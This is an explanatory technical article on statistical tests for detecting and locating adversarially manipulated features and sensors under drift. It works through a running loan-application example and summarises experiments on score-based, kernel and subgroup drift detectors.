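$$\gamma_j=\mathbb E_{x_{-j}}\Big[\phi\big(P_0(x_j|x_{-j}),\,P_1(x_j|x_{-j})\big)\Big]$$

where φ is any measure of how far apart two distributions are, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap. If φ is the KL divergence from the reference and the average runs over the deployment distribution, $\gamma_j$ is the second term of the chain rule with the other features placed first. It is the part of the total divergence that the other features leave unexplained.

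The lender has only samples, so it must estimate the conditional distributions, for example with nearest neighbours. For a given application, the lender ignores income, finds the k reference applications most similar in everything else, and collects their incomes. It does the same in the deployment sample, computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap between the two sets of incomes, and averages the gap over many applications. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. With many features, however, even the nearest neighbours can be quite different from the given application, in which case their incomes give a poor estimate of the conditional distribution.

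The alternative is to fit a density model to each sample. If the model is a multivariate normal distribution, a formula gives every conditional distribution. Normalizing flows, which are neural networks that transform data into a simple distribution, can fit more complicated shapes, but they supply only the joint density. To get the conditional density of income from a flow, the lender would have to compute the joint density at a grid of possible incomes while holding everything else fixed, then rescale the results. Repeating this for 25 features with 100 grid points each takes 2,500 evaluations per application.

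### One gradient for all the features

Kulinski and colleagues avoid the grid by comparing slopes. They use the score function, which is the gradient of the log density with respect to the input and is unrelated to an applicant's credit score. The definition of a conditional density gives

$$\log p(x_j|x_{-j})=\log p(x)-\log p(x_{-j})$$

Write $\partial_j$ for the slope in the direction of feature j, with the other features held fixed. The last term does not depend on feature j, so its slope is zero, which leaves

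$$\big[\nabla_x\log p(x)\big]_j=\partial_j\log p(x)=\partial_j\log p(x_j|x_{-j})$$

The left-hand side is component j of the gradient of the joint log density, so one gradient contains the conditional slopes of all the features. A neural network can compute this gradient in one forward and one backward pass. The test statistic for feature j is the average squared difference between its slopes under the two fitted models. Slopes are enough to compare smooth densities that are positive everywhere. If the logarithms of two such conditional densities have the same slope everywhere, they differ by a constant, which must be zero because both densities integrate to one.

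Slopes are less informative when the data form separate clusters. If job tenures cluster around 6 and 60 months with almost nobody in between, moving applicants from the first cluster to the second changes the clusters' sizes but hardly changes the slopes inside them. The method also needs numerical features, because a category such as occupation has no slope. Discrete versions of score methods do exist, however.

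With only two features, the statistic can show a lender that the relationship between them has changed, but not which one was manipulated. Suppose income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$ are normal, standardised, and correlated with coefficient $\rho$ in the reference sample, and a broker replaces the incomes with independent draws from the same marginal distribution. The difference between the income slopes is then $\rho(x_2-\rho x_1)/(1-\rho^2)$, and its average square over the reference distribution is $\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$. Debt gets the same value, even though the broker left the debts unchanged, because the distribution of debt given income has changed as well.

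With more features, the manipulated one can have a larger statistic than the others. For example, if income were manipulated and depended equally on three intact features that were unrelated to each other, its statistic would be three times as large as each of theirs. Kulinski and colleagues therefore treat the feature with the largest statistic as the manipulated one. A rejection for a single feature is weaker evidence, because an intact feature can also fail the test if it depends strongly on a manipulated one.

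### Mutual information as a measure of difficulty

Suppose the adversary controls a set of sensors A and cannot see the remaining sensors, written $\bar A$. The best disguise available is to reproduce the joint distribution of the sensors in A, independently of everything else. Kulinski and colleagues call this the marginal attack:

$$P_1(x)=P_0(x_A)\,P_0(x_{\bar A})$$

How much this changes the data depends on how much the two sets of sensors used to reveal about each other. Their mutual information measures this:

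$$I(X_A;X_{\bar A})=\sum_x P_0(x)\log\frac{P_0(x)}{P_0(x_A)\,P_0(x_{\bar A})}$$

The denominator is the attacked distribution, so the mutual information equals the KL divergence $D(P_0\|P_1)$, with the reference distribution first. If the mutual information is zero, the attack leaves the distribution unchanged and more data will not help detect it. A single observation is enough to detect the attack if the sensors all give identical readings. Kulinski and colleagues define the difficulty of an attack as the negative of this mutual information.

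For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, which gives

$$|\rho|=\sqrt{1-e^{-2I}}$$

A mutual information of 0.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) corresponds to a correlation of 0.57, and 0.01 nats to a correlation of 0.14. If the values were in bits, the correlations would be 0.49 and 0.12. When one sensor is compared with many others together, ρ is the multiple correlation. The other sensors jointly explain about 33% of the sensor's variance at 0.2 nats and about 2% at 0.01 nats.

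### Twenty-five simulated sensors

Kulinski and colleagues simulated networks of 25 sensors with four patterns of dependence: every sensor linked to every other, a ring, a grid, and random links. They set the strength of the links to give a chosen mutual information between the middle sensor and the other 24. Each sensor's readings clustered near the two ends of its range, but for the score test they deliberately fitted a normal distribution, which does not match that shape.

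For each pattern and strength, they ran 600 trials and attacked one sensor in half of them by shuffling its readings. To set the alarm thresholds, they repeatedly drew two samples from the pooled data, which simulates the null hypothesis, and recorded the size of the statistics. They used a Bonferroni correction for the 25 sensors. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of attacks that a test detected. For both measures, an alarm is correct only if the test also identified the right sensor.

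| Mutual information | Score test: precision, recall | Nearest neighbours: precision, recall | Marginal test: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93, 0.96 | 0.65, 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92, 0.86 | 0.61, 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.87, 0.55 | 0.56, 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.61, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Seconds per test | 0.044 | 2.246 | 0.200 |

The marginal test, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each sensor, fails as expected. The score test works well when the other sensors explain a fair part of the attacked sensor's readings, but at 0.01 it misses most attacks. The nearest-neighbour test catches more attacks at 0.01, but over half of its alarms are false, and it takes about fifty times as long as the score test.

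Some of the loss comes from having to search for the sensor. In a separate experiment where the operator already knew which sensor to check, recall was 0.88 instead of 0.55 at a mutual information of 0.05, but still only about 0.20 at 0.01.

With three attacked sensors, detection became easier but localisation became harder. At 0.2 the score test detected every attack. Kulinski and colleagues set the number of sensors for the test to flag, yet only 71% to 74% of the flagged sensors in the three regular networks were compromised. In the random networks the figure was 44%. Those networks link any two sensors with probability 0.1, which leaves about two of the 25 with no links on average. The other sensors' readings cannot reveal that an adversary is replaying an unlinked sensor, which may explain part of the gap.

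Localisation also needed more data than detection. In a simulated stream, short windows generally gave more precise alarms, but longer ones usually helped to find the compromised sensors. In the fully linked network, the share of compromised sensors found rose from 21% with windows of 200 readings to 76% with windows of 1,000. Kulinski and colleagues suggest starting with 500 readings.

### Natural drift on real data

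Apart from the attack, the simulated networks behaved the same way in both periods, but real sensors change over time even without an attack. Kulinski and colleagues also tested their method on household energy measurements, gas sensors, and daily COVID-19 deaths in ten places, again shuffling one feature's values in half of the trials. With thresholds from ordinary resampling, the test raised an alarm in every trial on the time-ordered data, whether or not there was an attack.

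They then calculated thresholds that allowed for ordinary change by splitting continuous stretches of clean data in half and measuring how much the halves differed. For comparison, they shuffled the time order of the whole dataset, which preserves the relationships between features but spreads any drift evenly over both samples. The table shows how well the score test, with a normal model and these thresholds, detected attacks, whether or not it identified the right feature.

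| Data | Time order shuffled: precision, recall | Time order kept: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.25%, 96.20% | 16.67%, 8.86% |
| Gas | 75.86%, 100% | 11.11%, 2.27% |
| COVID-19 | 75.00%, 82.76% | 0%, 0% |

Kulinski and colleagues attribute the low recall to natural drift in the clean data, which raised the thresholds so high that the manipulations fell below them. This cannot fully explain the results on the energy data. The percentages fit 79 attacked trials, of which the test detected 7, and 42 alarms in total. The other 35 alarms came from a similar number of clean trials, so the test raised alarms more often on clean data than on manipulated data. Perhaps the stretches used to set the thresholds drifted differently from those used for testing. The test named the right feature in only one trial.

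The shuffled results also need some caution because their false alarm rate is far above the nominal 5%. A recall of 96.20% with a precision of 75.25% means 76 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so roughly a third of the clean trials raised a false alarm. The results still show that the relationships between features carry enough information to expose the attack if nothing else changes.

A normalizing flow, which is a more flexible density model, helped only a little on the time-ordered energy data. It raised recall to 62.62%, but its precision was only 55%, compared with 50% for raising an alarm in every trial. Kulinski and colleagues conclude that telling harmless shifts from adversarial ones is difficult, and sometimes impossible, without further assumptions. The lender has the same problem when interest rates rise and the relationship between income and debt changes for everyone.

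One possible assumption is that normal change follows a known course. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) made this assumption for a research reactor at Purdue University in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings and reconstructs them, trained on 47 complete operating cycles and further recordings of 24 shutdowns. During an emergency shutdown, they replayed a 20-second recording of steady operation five times, so that the replayed instruments still showed high power. Large reconstruction errors revealed combinations of readings that did not belong together.

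Vasili and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 95% in identifying how many signals were false and for how long. The reactor's readings change much more during a shutdown than a household's energy use does in a normal week, but the detector had examples of that change, while a lender has no comparable set of examples of interest-rate rises.

### Faster ways to locate manipulated features

Later work has mostly improved localisation. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2023) introduced DataFix, which trains a random forest to separate reference data from new data. It removes the features that contribute most to the separation and trains again, until the forest can no longer separate the samples or half the features are gone. A final step selects the best stopping point from all the rounds. Removal helps with the problem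 of intact neighbours because, once the falsified income is out of the data, debt and tenure fit together as before and there is no reason to remove them too. The operator also does not need to know the number of manipulated features.

*Feature Shift Localization Network* introduces a neural network, FSL-Net, that does the search in one step. Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1,350 datasets in which they had manipulated some of the features. The network summarises each sample by means, histograms and learned statistics, compares the summaries, and estimates for each feature the probability that someone has altered it. On twelve test datasets it was about as accurate as DataFix and on average 36 times faster. For health records with 1,227 features, the time fell from up to 13 hours to 2 minutes. It also outperformed the tests of Kulinski and colleagues, even though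 those tests were given the number of manipulated features.

The comparison confirms that conditional information is needed. Feature-selection methods that score each feature separately failed completely when the manipulation only shuffled values, while DataFix, FSL-Net and the conditional tests could all locate such changes.

None of this solves the problem of natural drift. Both papers used random splits of each dataset into reference and new data, much like the shuffled condition above, so the samples differed only by the manipulation. The datasets included energy, gas and COVID-19, on which the earlier test had failed when the data were in time order. Barrabés and colleagues state that they assume both samples would come from the same distribution without manipulation. A lender could use FSL-Net to screen thousands of features quickly, but the features it flags may have changed for reasons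 other than manipulation.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) instead defines the responsible features as a small set S such that the distribution of all other features, given S and the label, has stayed the same. To test a candidate set, the method reweights the reference data until the features in that set match the new data. This suits a change that starts in a few features and spreads to the others through unchanged relationships. For example, more self-employed people may apply, with the income patterns usual for that group. A replayed sensor breaks its relationship with neighbouring sensors, so S would generally have to include intact neighbours as well as the replayed sensor.

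### When the adversary controls or sees more

All the tests across features need some unmanipulated data to compare with. If an adversary replays every sensor from the same past hour, the readings fit each other perfectly, and Kulinski and colleagues see no hope of detecting this from sensor data alone. An adversary can also escape detection by taking over only a group of sensors that depend on each other but hardly on the rest, because the marginal attack preserves the relationships inside the group. For example, income, employer and job tenure may all come from one payslip, and a forged payslip can change them consistently. Kulinski and colleagues warn that an adversary who changes correlated sensors together may defeat their method, and that operators who ignore this could become overconfident.

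The reactor experiment does not test this limit. Vasili and colleagues replayed up to six of nine signals but always left the same three untouched to give the detector something to compare with. Those three record whether each control rod is moving in, moving out or steady.

If every sensor is suspect, the operator can compare each one with its own past readings. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) does this with TimesFM, a general forecasting model from Google. The detector predicts each sensor's next reading from its earlier ones and raises an alarm when the errors become too large. It does not use relationships between sensors, so it doesn't need any of them to be intact. On a simulated power grid, it detected replays of all the sensors about as well as conventional methods, or better.

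They also considered an adversary who knows the system and the operator's main detector exactly. Such an adversary can add small errors that push the operator's estimate steadily in one direction while barely raising the alarm rate. The forecasting model reliably detected these attacks, but the adversary did not know about this second detector and could have adjusted the attack to it if they had.

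Forecasting errors may also give only brief warning, because the operator's estimates can adapt to replayed readings, which are consistent with each other. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) describes conditions under which a detector that compares readings with estimates may raise an alarm just after the replay starts but not later. Forecasting is less useful to the lender because successive loan applications come from different people, unlike a sensor's readings of the same machine, so one application is little help in predicting the next.

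Kulinski and colleagues also assume in their experiments that a compromised sensor stays compromised. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) describes attacks in which the choice and number of sensors can change at any time. An adversary who rotates among five sensors manipulates each for only a fifth of a long window, which dilutes the change in each sensor. Shorter windows reduce the dilution but leave less data for each test.

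The assumption that the adversary cannot see the intact sensors is the hardest to apply to lending. A broker who fills in the whole form knows the client's debts, or can ask. The broker can then choose an income typical of applicants with those debts, and if the choices follow $P_0(x_j|x_{-j})$ exactly, the joint distribution does not change. Imperfect imitation can also work. In the experiments with DataFix and FSL-Net, one manipulation replaced numerical values with a nearest-neighbour model's predictions. FSL-Net had trouble locating the altered features because their values had changed so little, but DataFix did better.

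Perfect imitation limits what the broker can gain. If the joint distribution of the features is unchanged, so is the distribution of credit scores, since the lender's model calculates the score from those features. The broker can make unusually risky clients look like ordinary applicants, but cannot raise the overall approval rate above its reference level without changing the joint distribution.

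## Testing within known groups and contexts

The sensor tests failed on time-ordered data because they could not distinguish ordinary change from an attack. But operators often know where ordinary change comes from. The lender, for instance, may expect more self-employed applicants in some months than in others. Cobb and Van Looveren's context-aware test uses this knowledge by letting the distribution of a context variable C change without raising an alarm.

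Suppose the context is whether an applicant is an employee or self-employed. The 5,000 reference applications include 4,000 from employees, 35% of whom state an income above 40,000, and 1,000 from self-employed people, 10% of whom do. Last month 600 employees and 400 self-employed people applied, and the percentages within the groups were still 35% and 10%. The overall share above 40,000 fell from 30% to 25% because a larger proportion of applicants were self-employed. The two-proportion z-test on the overall shares gives z = −3.2 and a p-value of 0.0015, so it raises an alarm even though the share within each group did not change.

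### Deployment as a treatment

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when doctors give a drug mostly to older patients. Treated and untreated patients will then differ even if the drug does nothing, so the researchers compare patients of the same age. In Cobb and Van Looveren's approach, the deployment period corresponds to the drug, the features X to the outcome, and the context C to age. Z is 1 for an application in the deployment sample and 0 for one in the reference sample.

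In the language of causal inference, each case has two potential outcomes: $X^0$, the application that would arrive under reference conditions, and $X^1$, the one that would arrive under deployment conditions. The data contain only one of them. Comparing the samples within a context still reveals the effect of deployment if

$$Z \perp (X^0,X^1)\,|\,C$$

which means that once C is known, sample membership gives no further information about the potential outcomes. This condition, called unconfoundedness, is hard to justify in most drug studies. Cobb and Van Looveren obtain it by assuming a model of how the data arise. The period determines the distribution of contexts, and the context and the period together then determine the distribution of the inputs.

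The propensity score, $e(c)=P(Z=1|C=c)$, is the probability that an application with context $c$ belongs to the deployment sample. In the example it is 600/4,600, or 13%, for employees and 400/1,400, or 29%, for the self-employed. Causal studies usually require $0<e(c)<1$ in every context, known as the overlap condition, because a comparison needs cases with both $Z=0$ and $Z=1$. Cobb and Van Looveren require it only for contexts that occur in deployment. If only self-employed people had applied last month, the lender could still compare them with earlier self-employed applicants. But if students applied for the first time, their propensity score would be 1 and the lender would have no earlier student applicants to compare them with.

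### A conditional version of MMD

The squared MMD between the two conditional distributions measures how much the inputs have changed in one context:

$$U(c)=\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P_0(X|C=c),\,P_1(X|C=c)\big)$$

The test statistic estimates the average of U(c) over the deployment contexts, $\mathbb E[U(C)\,|\,Z=1]$. Researchers in causal inference call the analogous quantity the average effect of treatment on the treated. With a Gaussian kernel, this average is zero only if the conditional distribution of the inputs is unchanged in essentially every deployment context.

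If the contexts are a few groups, the lender can compare each group's applications directly. The requested amount, by contrast, differs in nearly every application, so an estimate of U(c) has to borrow from applications with similar amounts. Cobb and Van Looveren do this with a second kernel l, which measures how alike two contexts are, and a weighted MMD:

$$\hat U(c)=\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,k(x_i,x_j)+\sum_{i,j}b_ib_j\,k(y_i,y_j)-2\sum_{i,j}a_ib_j\,k(x_i,y_j)$$

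The $x_i$ are the reference inputs and the $y_j$ the deployment inputs. The reference weights are

$$a(c)=(L_0+\lambda_0 n_0 I)^{-1}\,l_0(c)$$

where $L_0$ contains the similarities among the $n_0$ reference contexts, $l_0(c)$ contains their similarities to c, and $\lambda_0$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The weights b come from the deployment sample in the same way. An application counts for more if its context is close to c, and for less if many others in its sample have similar contexts. With two groups, and a kernel l that equals 1 within a group and 0 between groups, each of a group's m members in the reference sample has weight $1/(m+\lambda_0 n_0)$, which is nearly a simple average over the group.

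Using the same contexts both to estimate U and to average it would bias the result. Cobb and Van Looveren therefore set aside a quarter of the deployment contexts and average U over those.

### Why ordinary shuffling fails

An ordinary permutation test treats every assignment of sample labels as equally likely. In the example, shuffling all 6,000 labels produces deployment samples with about 23% self-employed applicants, but the real deployment sample had 40%. Because the shuffled samples have the same mix of groups, their shares above 40,000 differ only by chance, and the observed fall of five percentage points looks extreme.

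The conditional statistic reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the constant $\lambda_0$ and the borrowing from similar contexts make the correction for the changed mix imperfect. The uncorrected part of the change remains in the observed statistic, but shuffling the labels removes it, so the p-value can be too small.

Cobb and Van Looveren instead use a method the statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed in 1984. They fit a classifier that estimates e(c) from the contexts, then put each application into a redrawn deployment sample with probability e(c), which is 13% for every employee and 29% for every self-employed applicant. The redrawn samples have about 600 employees and 400 self-employed people, and their share above 40,000 is again about five points below that of the redrawn reference samples, so the observed fall is now typical. The p-value is the fraction of redrawn statistics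 that exceed the observed one.

This method makes a separate random draw for each application, so the sizes of the redrawn samples vary. Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026) hold the sizes fixed in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*. They prove that the false-alarm rate then stays at or below α for any amount of data, if the tester knows the true propensity score. The lender has to estimate the score, so the guarantee is approximate. With only a few groups, it is simpler to shuffle the labels separately within each group. This keeps every group's size in both samples unchanged and needs no propensity score.

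Continuous contexts are harder in principle. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that if a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α for all continuous distributions that satisfy the null hypothesis, its power cannot exceed α against any alternative, which makes it useless. Applicants who ask for 10,000 and 10,001 could in theory have completely different incomes, and no sample contains enough applications for exactly 10,000 to rule this out. A useful test must therefore make a further assumption, for example that incomes change smoothly with the requested amount. The kernel l builds in such an assumption, but the guarantee against false alarms weakens if l treats very different contexts as alike.

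### Two kinds of change, two tests

In a different month, 800 employees and 200 self-employed people apply, which is the usual mix. But a broker has inflated some incomes, and 20% of the self-employed now state more than 40,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the kernel k equal 1 if two incomes are on the same side of 40,000 and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD between two groups of applications is then twice the squared difference between their shares above 40,000.

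| | Only the shares change | One group's contents change |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed among applicants | 20% to 40% | 20% to 20% |
| Employees above 40,000 | 35% to 35% | 35% to 35% |
| Self-employed above 40,000 | 10% to 10% | 10% to 20% |
| All applicants above 40,000 | 30% to 25% | 30% to 32% |
| Plain squared MMD | 0.0050 (p ≈ 0.0015) | 0.0008 (p ≈ 0.21) |
| Conditional squared MMD | 0 (p = 1) | 0.0040 (p ≈ 0.01) |

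The conditional test detects the manipulation, which the plain test misses, and avoids the plain test's false alarm in the harmless month. In practice, the percentages within groups would also vary by chance, which would add about 0.0008 to the conditional statistic on average. The value of 0.0040 is five times as large.

Averaging over contexts still dilutes the evidence. A z-test on the self-employed alone gives z = 4.0 and a p-value of 0.00006, far below the conditional test's 0.01. A Bonferroni correction for two groups only doubles that p-value. The average gives the self-employed a weight of 20%, and the employees add only noise. A broker could lower that weight further by also submitting many ordinary applications from employees. Moskvichev and colleagues study a version of conditional MMD that does not weight contexts by their frequency. In their simulations, it was the most powerful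 version against some changes and the least powerful against others. If the lender has only a few groups, testing each one separately seems better. The average is more useful when there are many contexts or when they vary continuously.

### Measured false alarms and power

Cobb and Van Looveren ran each of their experiments 100 times and measured the largest gap between the distribution of the 100 p-values and the uniform distribution that a valid test produces. For a valid test, this gap lies between 0.046 and 0.146 in 95% of cases. They report the gap rather than false-alarm rates at a single significance level because those rates vary a lot with the level chosen.

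In the simplest experiment, the context followed a normal distribution and the input was the context plus random noise. The deployment contexts covered a narrower range than the reference contexts, but the relation between context and input stayed the same. Both samples had 1,000 observations.

| Standard deviation of deployment contexts (reference: 1) | Plain MMD, gap | Conditional MMD, gap |
|---|---|---|
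| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A gap of 0.96 towards low p-values means that about 96% of them were at or below 0.04. Plain MMD therefore raised a false alarm at the 5% level in at least 96% of the runs once the range of contexts had halved. The inputs had changed, but these detections count as false alarms because the operator wanted to allow that change. The conditional test stayed within the normal range. In a similar experiment with a single cluster of deployment contexts, the gap rose to between 0.37 and 0.55 when Cobb and Van Looveren averaged U over the contexts of both samples instead of the deployment contexts alone.

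They also tried a shortcut, selecting reference cases whose contexts match the deployment contexts and then running plain MMD. This worked fairly well with one simple context variable but poorly when the context was a model's predicted probabilities for six classes of images. When the deployment images all came from one predicted class, the gap was 0.89, compared with 0.08 for the conditional test. Matching requires estimating the density of contexts, which is difficult in six dimensions. The shortcut also loses power because plain MMD still compares cases across different contexts, which adds noise.

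The same images can also be used to compare the tests' power. Each of the six classes contained several kinds of object, and a change replaced the kinds in one or more classes with others. The mix of predictions stayed the same, so there was no permitted change for plain MMD to detect. The table gives the probability that a run with a change has a lower p-value than a run without one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

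| Sample size | One class changed: plain, conditional | All six changed: plain, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.89, 0.84 |
| 256 | 0.59, 0.65 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| 512 | 0.58, 0.82 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| 1,024 | 0.65, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 0.69, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.98 |

Conditioning helped greatly when the change affected a single class and there were at least 512 images, but it did not help with 128 images. Plain MMD did just as well when every class changed, which is less typical of manipulation.

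The documentation of Alibi Detect, the software library that contains the test, gives examples of the test's power at the 5% level. One uses posts from online newsgroups, with a topic classifier's predictions as the context and 50 runs per setting. When two topics became more common and two less common, in samples of 2,000 posts, plain MMD consistently reported drift while the conditional test stayed calibrated. When the baseball and hockey posts disappeared from a broader "recreation" group, with roughly 1,000 posts per sample, plain MMD detected the change in 94% of runs and the conditional test in all of them. This comparison slightly favors plain MMD, because removing those posts also shrank the group's share. A further experiment mixed 100 film reviews into 1,000 posts, and plain MMD detected the change in 100% of runs and the conditional test in 96%.

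Alibi Detect's other example, *Context-aware drift detection on ECGs*, monitors heartbeats. The reference data contained three types of heartbeat, while the test data contained only the normal type. Over 300 runs, plain MMD gave p-values that were mostly zero, but the conditional test stayed calibrated. When half of the 200 test heartbeats contained random noise, the conditional test raised an alarm in 99% of runs.

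### When the manipulator controls the context

None of these experiments involved a person who wanted to escape detection. Cobb and Van Looveren want the test to be "completely insensitive" to changes that the context explains, but this is a weakness when applicants can choose their context.

Suppose the lender's model scores employees higher than self-employed people with the same figures. Brokers tell half of their self-employed clients to describe themselves as employees, and adjust those clients' incomes so that 35% of them state more than 40,000. If all the self-employed applicants come through these brokers, the deployment sample has 900 apparent employees and 100 self-employed people. The income distribution within each group is unchanged, so the conditional statistic is zero. Plain MMD on income also misses the scheme, because the overall share above 40,000 rises only to 32.5%. But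 the share of self-employed applicants has fallen from 20% to 10%, and a z-test on that share gives z = −7.5.

Causal inference can help explain the failure. Researchers normally condition on characteristics that patients had before treatment. If they compared only patients with the same blood pressure after taking a blood-pressure drug, they would remove much of the drug's effect from the comparison. In the lender's case, deploying the model leads people to change their stated employment, so conditioning on stated employment removes the part of the effect that occurs through that change. Unconfoundedness does not prevent this, because it concerns only the inputs given the context, and Cobb and Van Looveren's assumed model allows the period to affect the context in any way.

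The conditional test can still catch people who change only the context. In the heartbeat example, where time is the context, the software's developers gave 40% of the test segments the wrong time stamp. With 500 segments per sample, the test raised an alarm in all 300 runs. The lender's case is harder, because if the 100 clients who switched groups had kept their real incomes, the share of apparent employees above 40,000 would have fallen only from 35% to 32.2%, which gives z = −1.6. A mismatch in one applicant out of nine is too rare to detect with this one feature and this much data.

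A manipulator might also use a new context. Seldon's *Context-Aware Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, the current documentation of the test, assumes that all deployment contexts fall within the range of the reference contexts. If a broker invents a new occupation, applications that list it have propensity scores approaching 1. These applications then stay in nearly every redrawn deployment sample and raise the redrawn statistics along with the observed one, so they provide hardly any evidence of drift. This problem did not arise with the film reviews because the topic classifier had to assign them to existing topics, where their contents stood out. The lender should check for new contexts before running the test and report them separately.

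### Predictions as the context

Cobb and Van Looveren suggest using the model's own predictions as a context, as the experiments with images and newsgroup posts did. Seldon, which develops the Alibi Detect library, explains in *Context-Aware Drift Detection with Alibi Detect* that this allows predictions to change as long as the data change in the expected way. This is sensible for natural drift. If the lender attracts better applicants, approvals will rise, and the newly approved applications will look like earlier approved ones.

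A careful manipulator produces the same pattern. Suppose the lender used to approve 60% of applications, and a broker rewrites weak applications to resemble typical approved ones. Approvals rise to 66%, but the approved applications look as they did before, and so do the declined ones. A test conditional on the decision finds nothing, because the lender set it up to allow changes in the approval rate, which is what the broker wanted to raise. A z-test on the approval rate gives z = 3.6 with 5,000 reference and 1,000 deployment applications. This result doesn't show whether the new applicants are honest, but it gives the lender a reason to investigate.

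Conditioning on the score can reveal less careful gaming. If many applicants just move their job tenure past 24 months, tenures of 24 or 25 months will become more common among applications with a given score. Conditioning also prevents an ordinary change in the quality of applicants from causing an alarm. Predictions are therefore a useful context for finding unusual ways of getting a good score, as long as the lender also monitors the scores themselves.

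### Safe contexts and a separate test of shares

Seldon advises users to include in the context anything they want to allow to change. For adversarial drift, the lender also has to consider who can change each variable. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes a lack of work on how practitioners can specify which changes a detector should report.

| Possible context | Who can change it |
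|---|---|
| Stated occupation | The applicant, by giving another answer |
| Model's score or decision | Anyone who can change the model's inputs |
| Broker or channel | Brokers, by opening new accounts or sending clients to the website |
| Age, from an identity document | Nobody without a forged document, but a broker can choose which clients to bring |
| Market interest rate | No applicant |

The safest variables are those that applicants cannot influence, such as the interest rate, but these often violate the overlap condition. A reference sample from one spring may contain only one interest rate, leaving no reference applications to compare with those made at a new rate. The lender would need reference data from several years. Verified personal characteristics such as age usually overlap well and are hard to falsify, but a broker can still change the mix of ages by selecting or inventing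 clients.

For this reason the lender should test the distribution of C separately, whichever context it chooses. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the total change into changes within groups, which the conditional test covers, and the change in group shares, which the separate test covers. A Bonferroni correction sets the significance level of each test at 0.025. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) similarly uses two statistics for concept drift, one for the distribution of the inputs and another for the relation between inputs and labels, so that each alarm shows which type of change occurred. The second statistic needs labels, which the lender would not have in time.

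Testing the shares brings back the alarms about harmless changes that the context variable was meant to prevent. In the month when the self-employed share rose to 40%, such a test would give z = 13.7. The lender can reduce these alarms by testing the less trustworthy context variable given a more trustworthy one. For example, it could test whether applicants of the same age and region still describe themselves as employees as often as before, and then whether incomes have changed given employment status. An ordinary rise in young applicants would affect neither test, but a broker who relabels clients would change the result of the first. If payroll or tax records are available for a random sample of applicants, the lender can also compare stated with verified employment, which requires no assumption about how the shares normally move.

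## Searching for the affected subgroup

The coached broker with 5% of the applications stood out only because the lender tested that broker's clients separately. Usually nobody knows which group to test, and there are too many to check by hand. Ten attributes with five values each define more than 60 million possible groups, such as young self-employed applicants from one broker. A computer can check many of them quickly, but the more groups it checks, the more will look suspicious by chance.

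### Monitoring every common combination

*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2025) presents DriftInspector, a method that monitors a model's performance in thousands of groups at once. To use it, the lender first describes each application by attributes with coarse values, such as "self-employed", "income 30,000 to 40,000" and "broker 17". A group is all the applications that share a combination of these values.

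DriftInspector searches the training data for every combination that covers at least a minimum share of the applications, for example 1%. It can skip most of the 60 million combinations, because adding a condition never makes a group larger. If self-employed clients of broker 17 make up less than 1% of applications, so does every narrower group among them. The list of groups stays fixed while the model is in use.

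DriftInspector then finds which groups each new application belongs to. For a group with three conditions, it gives each condition a weight of one third, adds up the weights of those the application meets, and rounds down. The result is 1 if the application meets all three and 0 otherwise. A single matrix multiplication does this for all applications and groups, which makes the method at least 100 times faster than running the next fastest drift detector on every group separately.

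DriftInspector then compares each group's performance in the two periods. If the model was right about a of the group's members and wrong about b, the estimated accuracy μ and its variance ν are

$$\mu=\frac{a+1}{a+b+2},\qquad \nu=\frac{(a+1)(b+1)}{(a+b+2)^2(a+b+3)}$$

The added constants stop very small groups from looking too certain. Five correct predictions out of five give an estimate of 6/7, not 1. With subscripts 0 and 1 for the reference and deployment samples, the test statistic is

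$$t=\frac{|\mu_0-\mu_1|}{\sqrt{\nu_0+\nu_1}}$$

This has the form of Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances. In their experiments, Giobergia and colleagues raise an alarm if t exceeds 5 in any group. The whole population counts as one of the groups, so the method also monitors overall accuracy.

A group with 5% of the lender's applications has 250 members in the reference sample and 50 in the deployment sample. Suppose the model's accuracy on this group falls from 90% (225 of 250) to 70% (35 of 50). Then t is only 3.1, which is too low to set off the alarm. The alarm goes off only if the model is right about 27 or fewer of the 50.

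### Experiments with DriftInspector

Giobergia and colleagues illustrate the problem with Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people whose income bracket a model has to predict. In their example, women under 36 who work in the private sector, about 10% of the people in the data, start earning more. The model used to predict nearly all of their income brackets correctly and now often gets them wrong, but the change in its overall accuracy is barely visible on a chart.

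A change that looks small on a chart can still be statistically significant. If accuracy in this group fell from 95% to 55%, overall accuracy would drop by four percentage points, for example from 87% to 83%. With about 4,000 people in each sample, as in the experiments, z would be about 5, so a test on overall accuracy would detect the change. If the group made up only 2% of the people, the same fall would lower overall accuracy by 0.8 points and z would be about 1, but DriftInspector's t for that group would be about 6.4.

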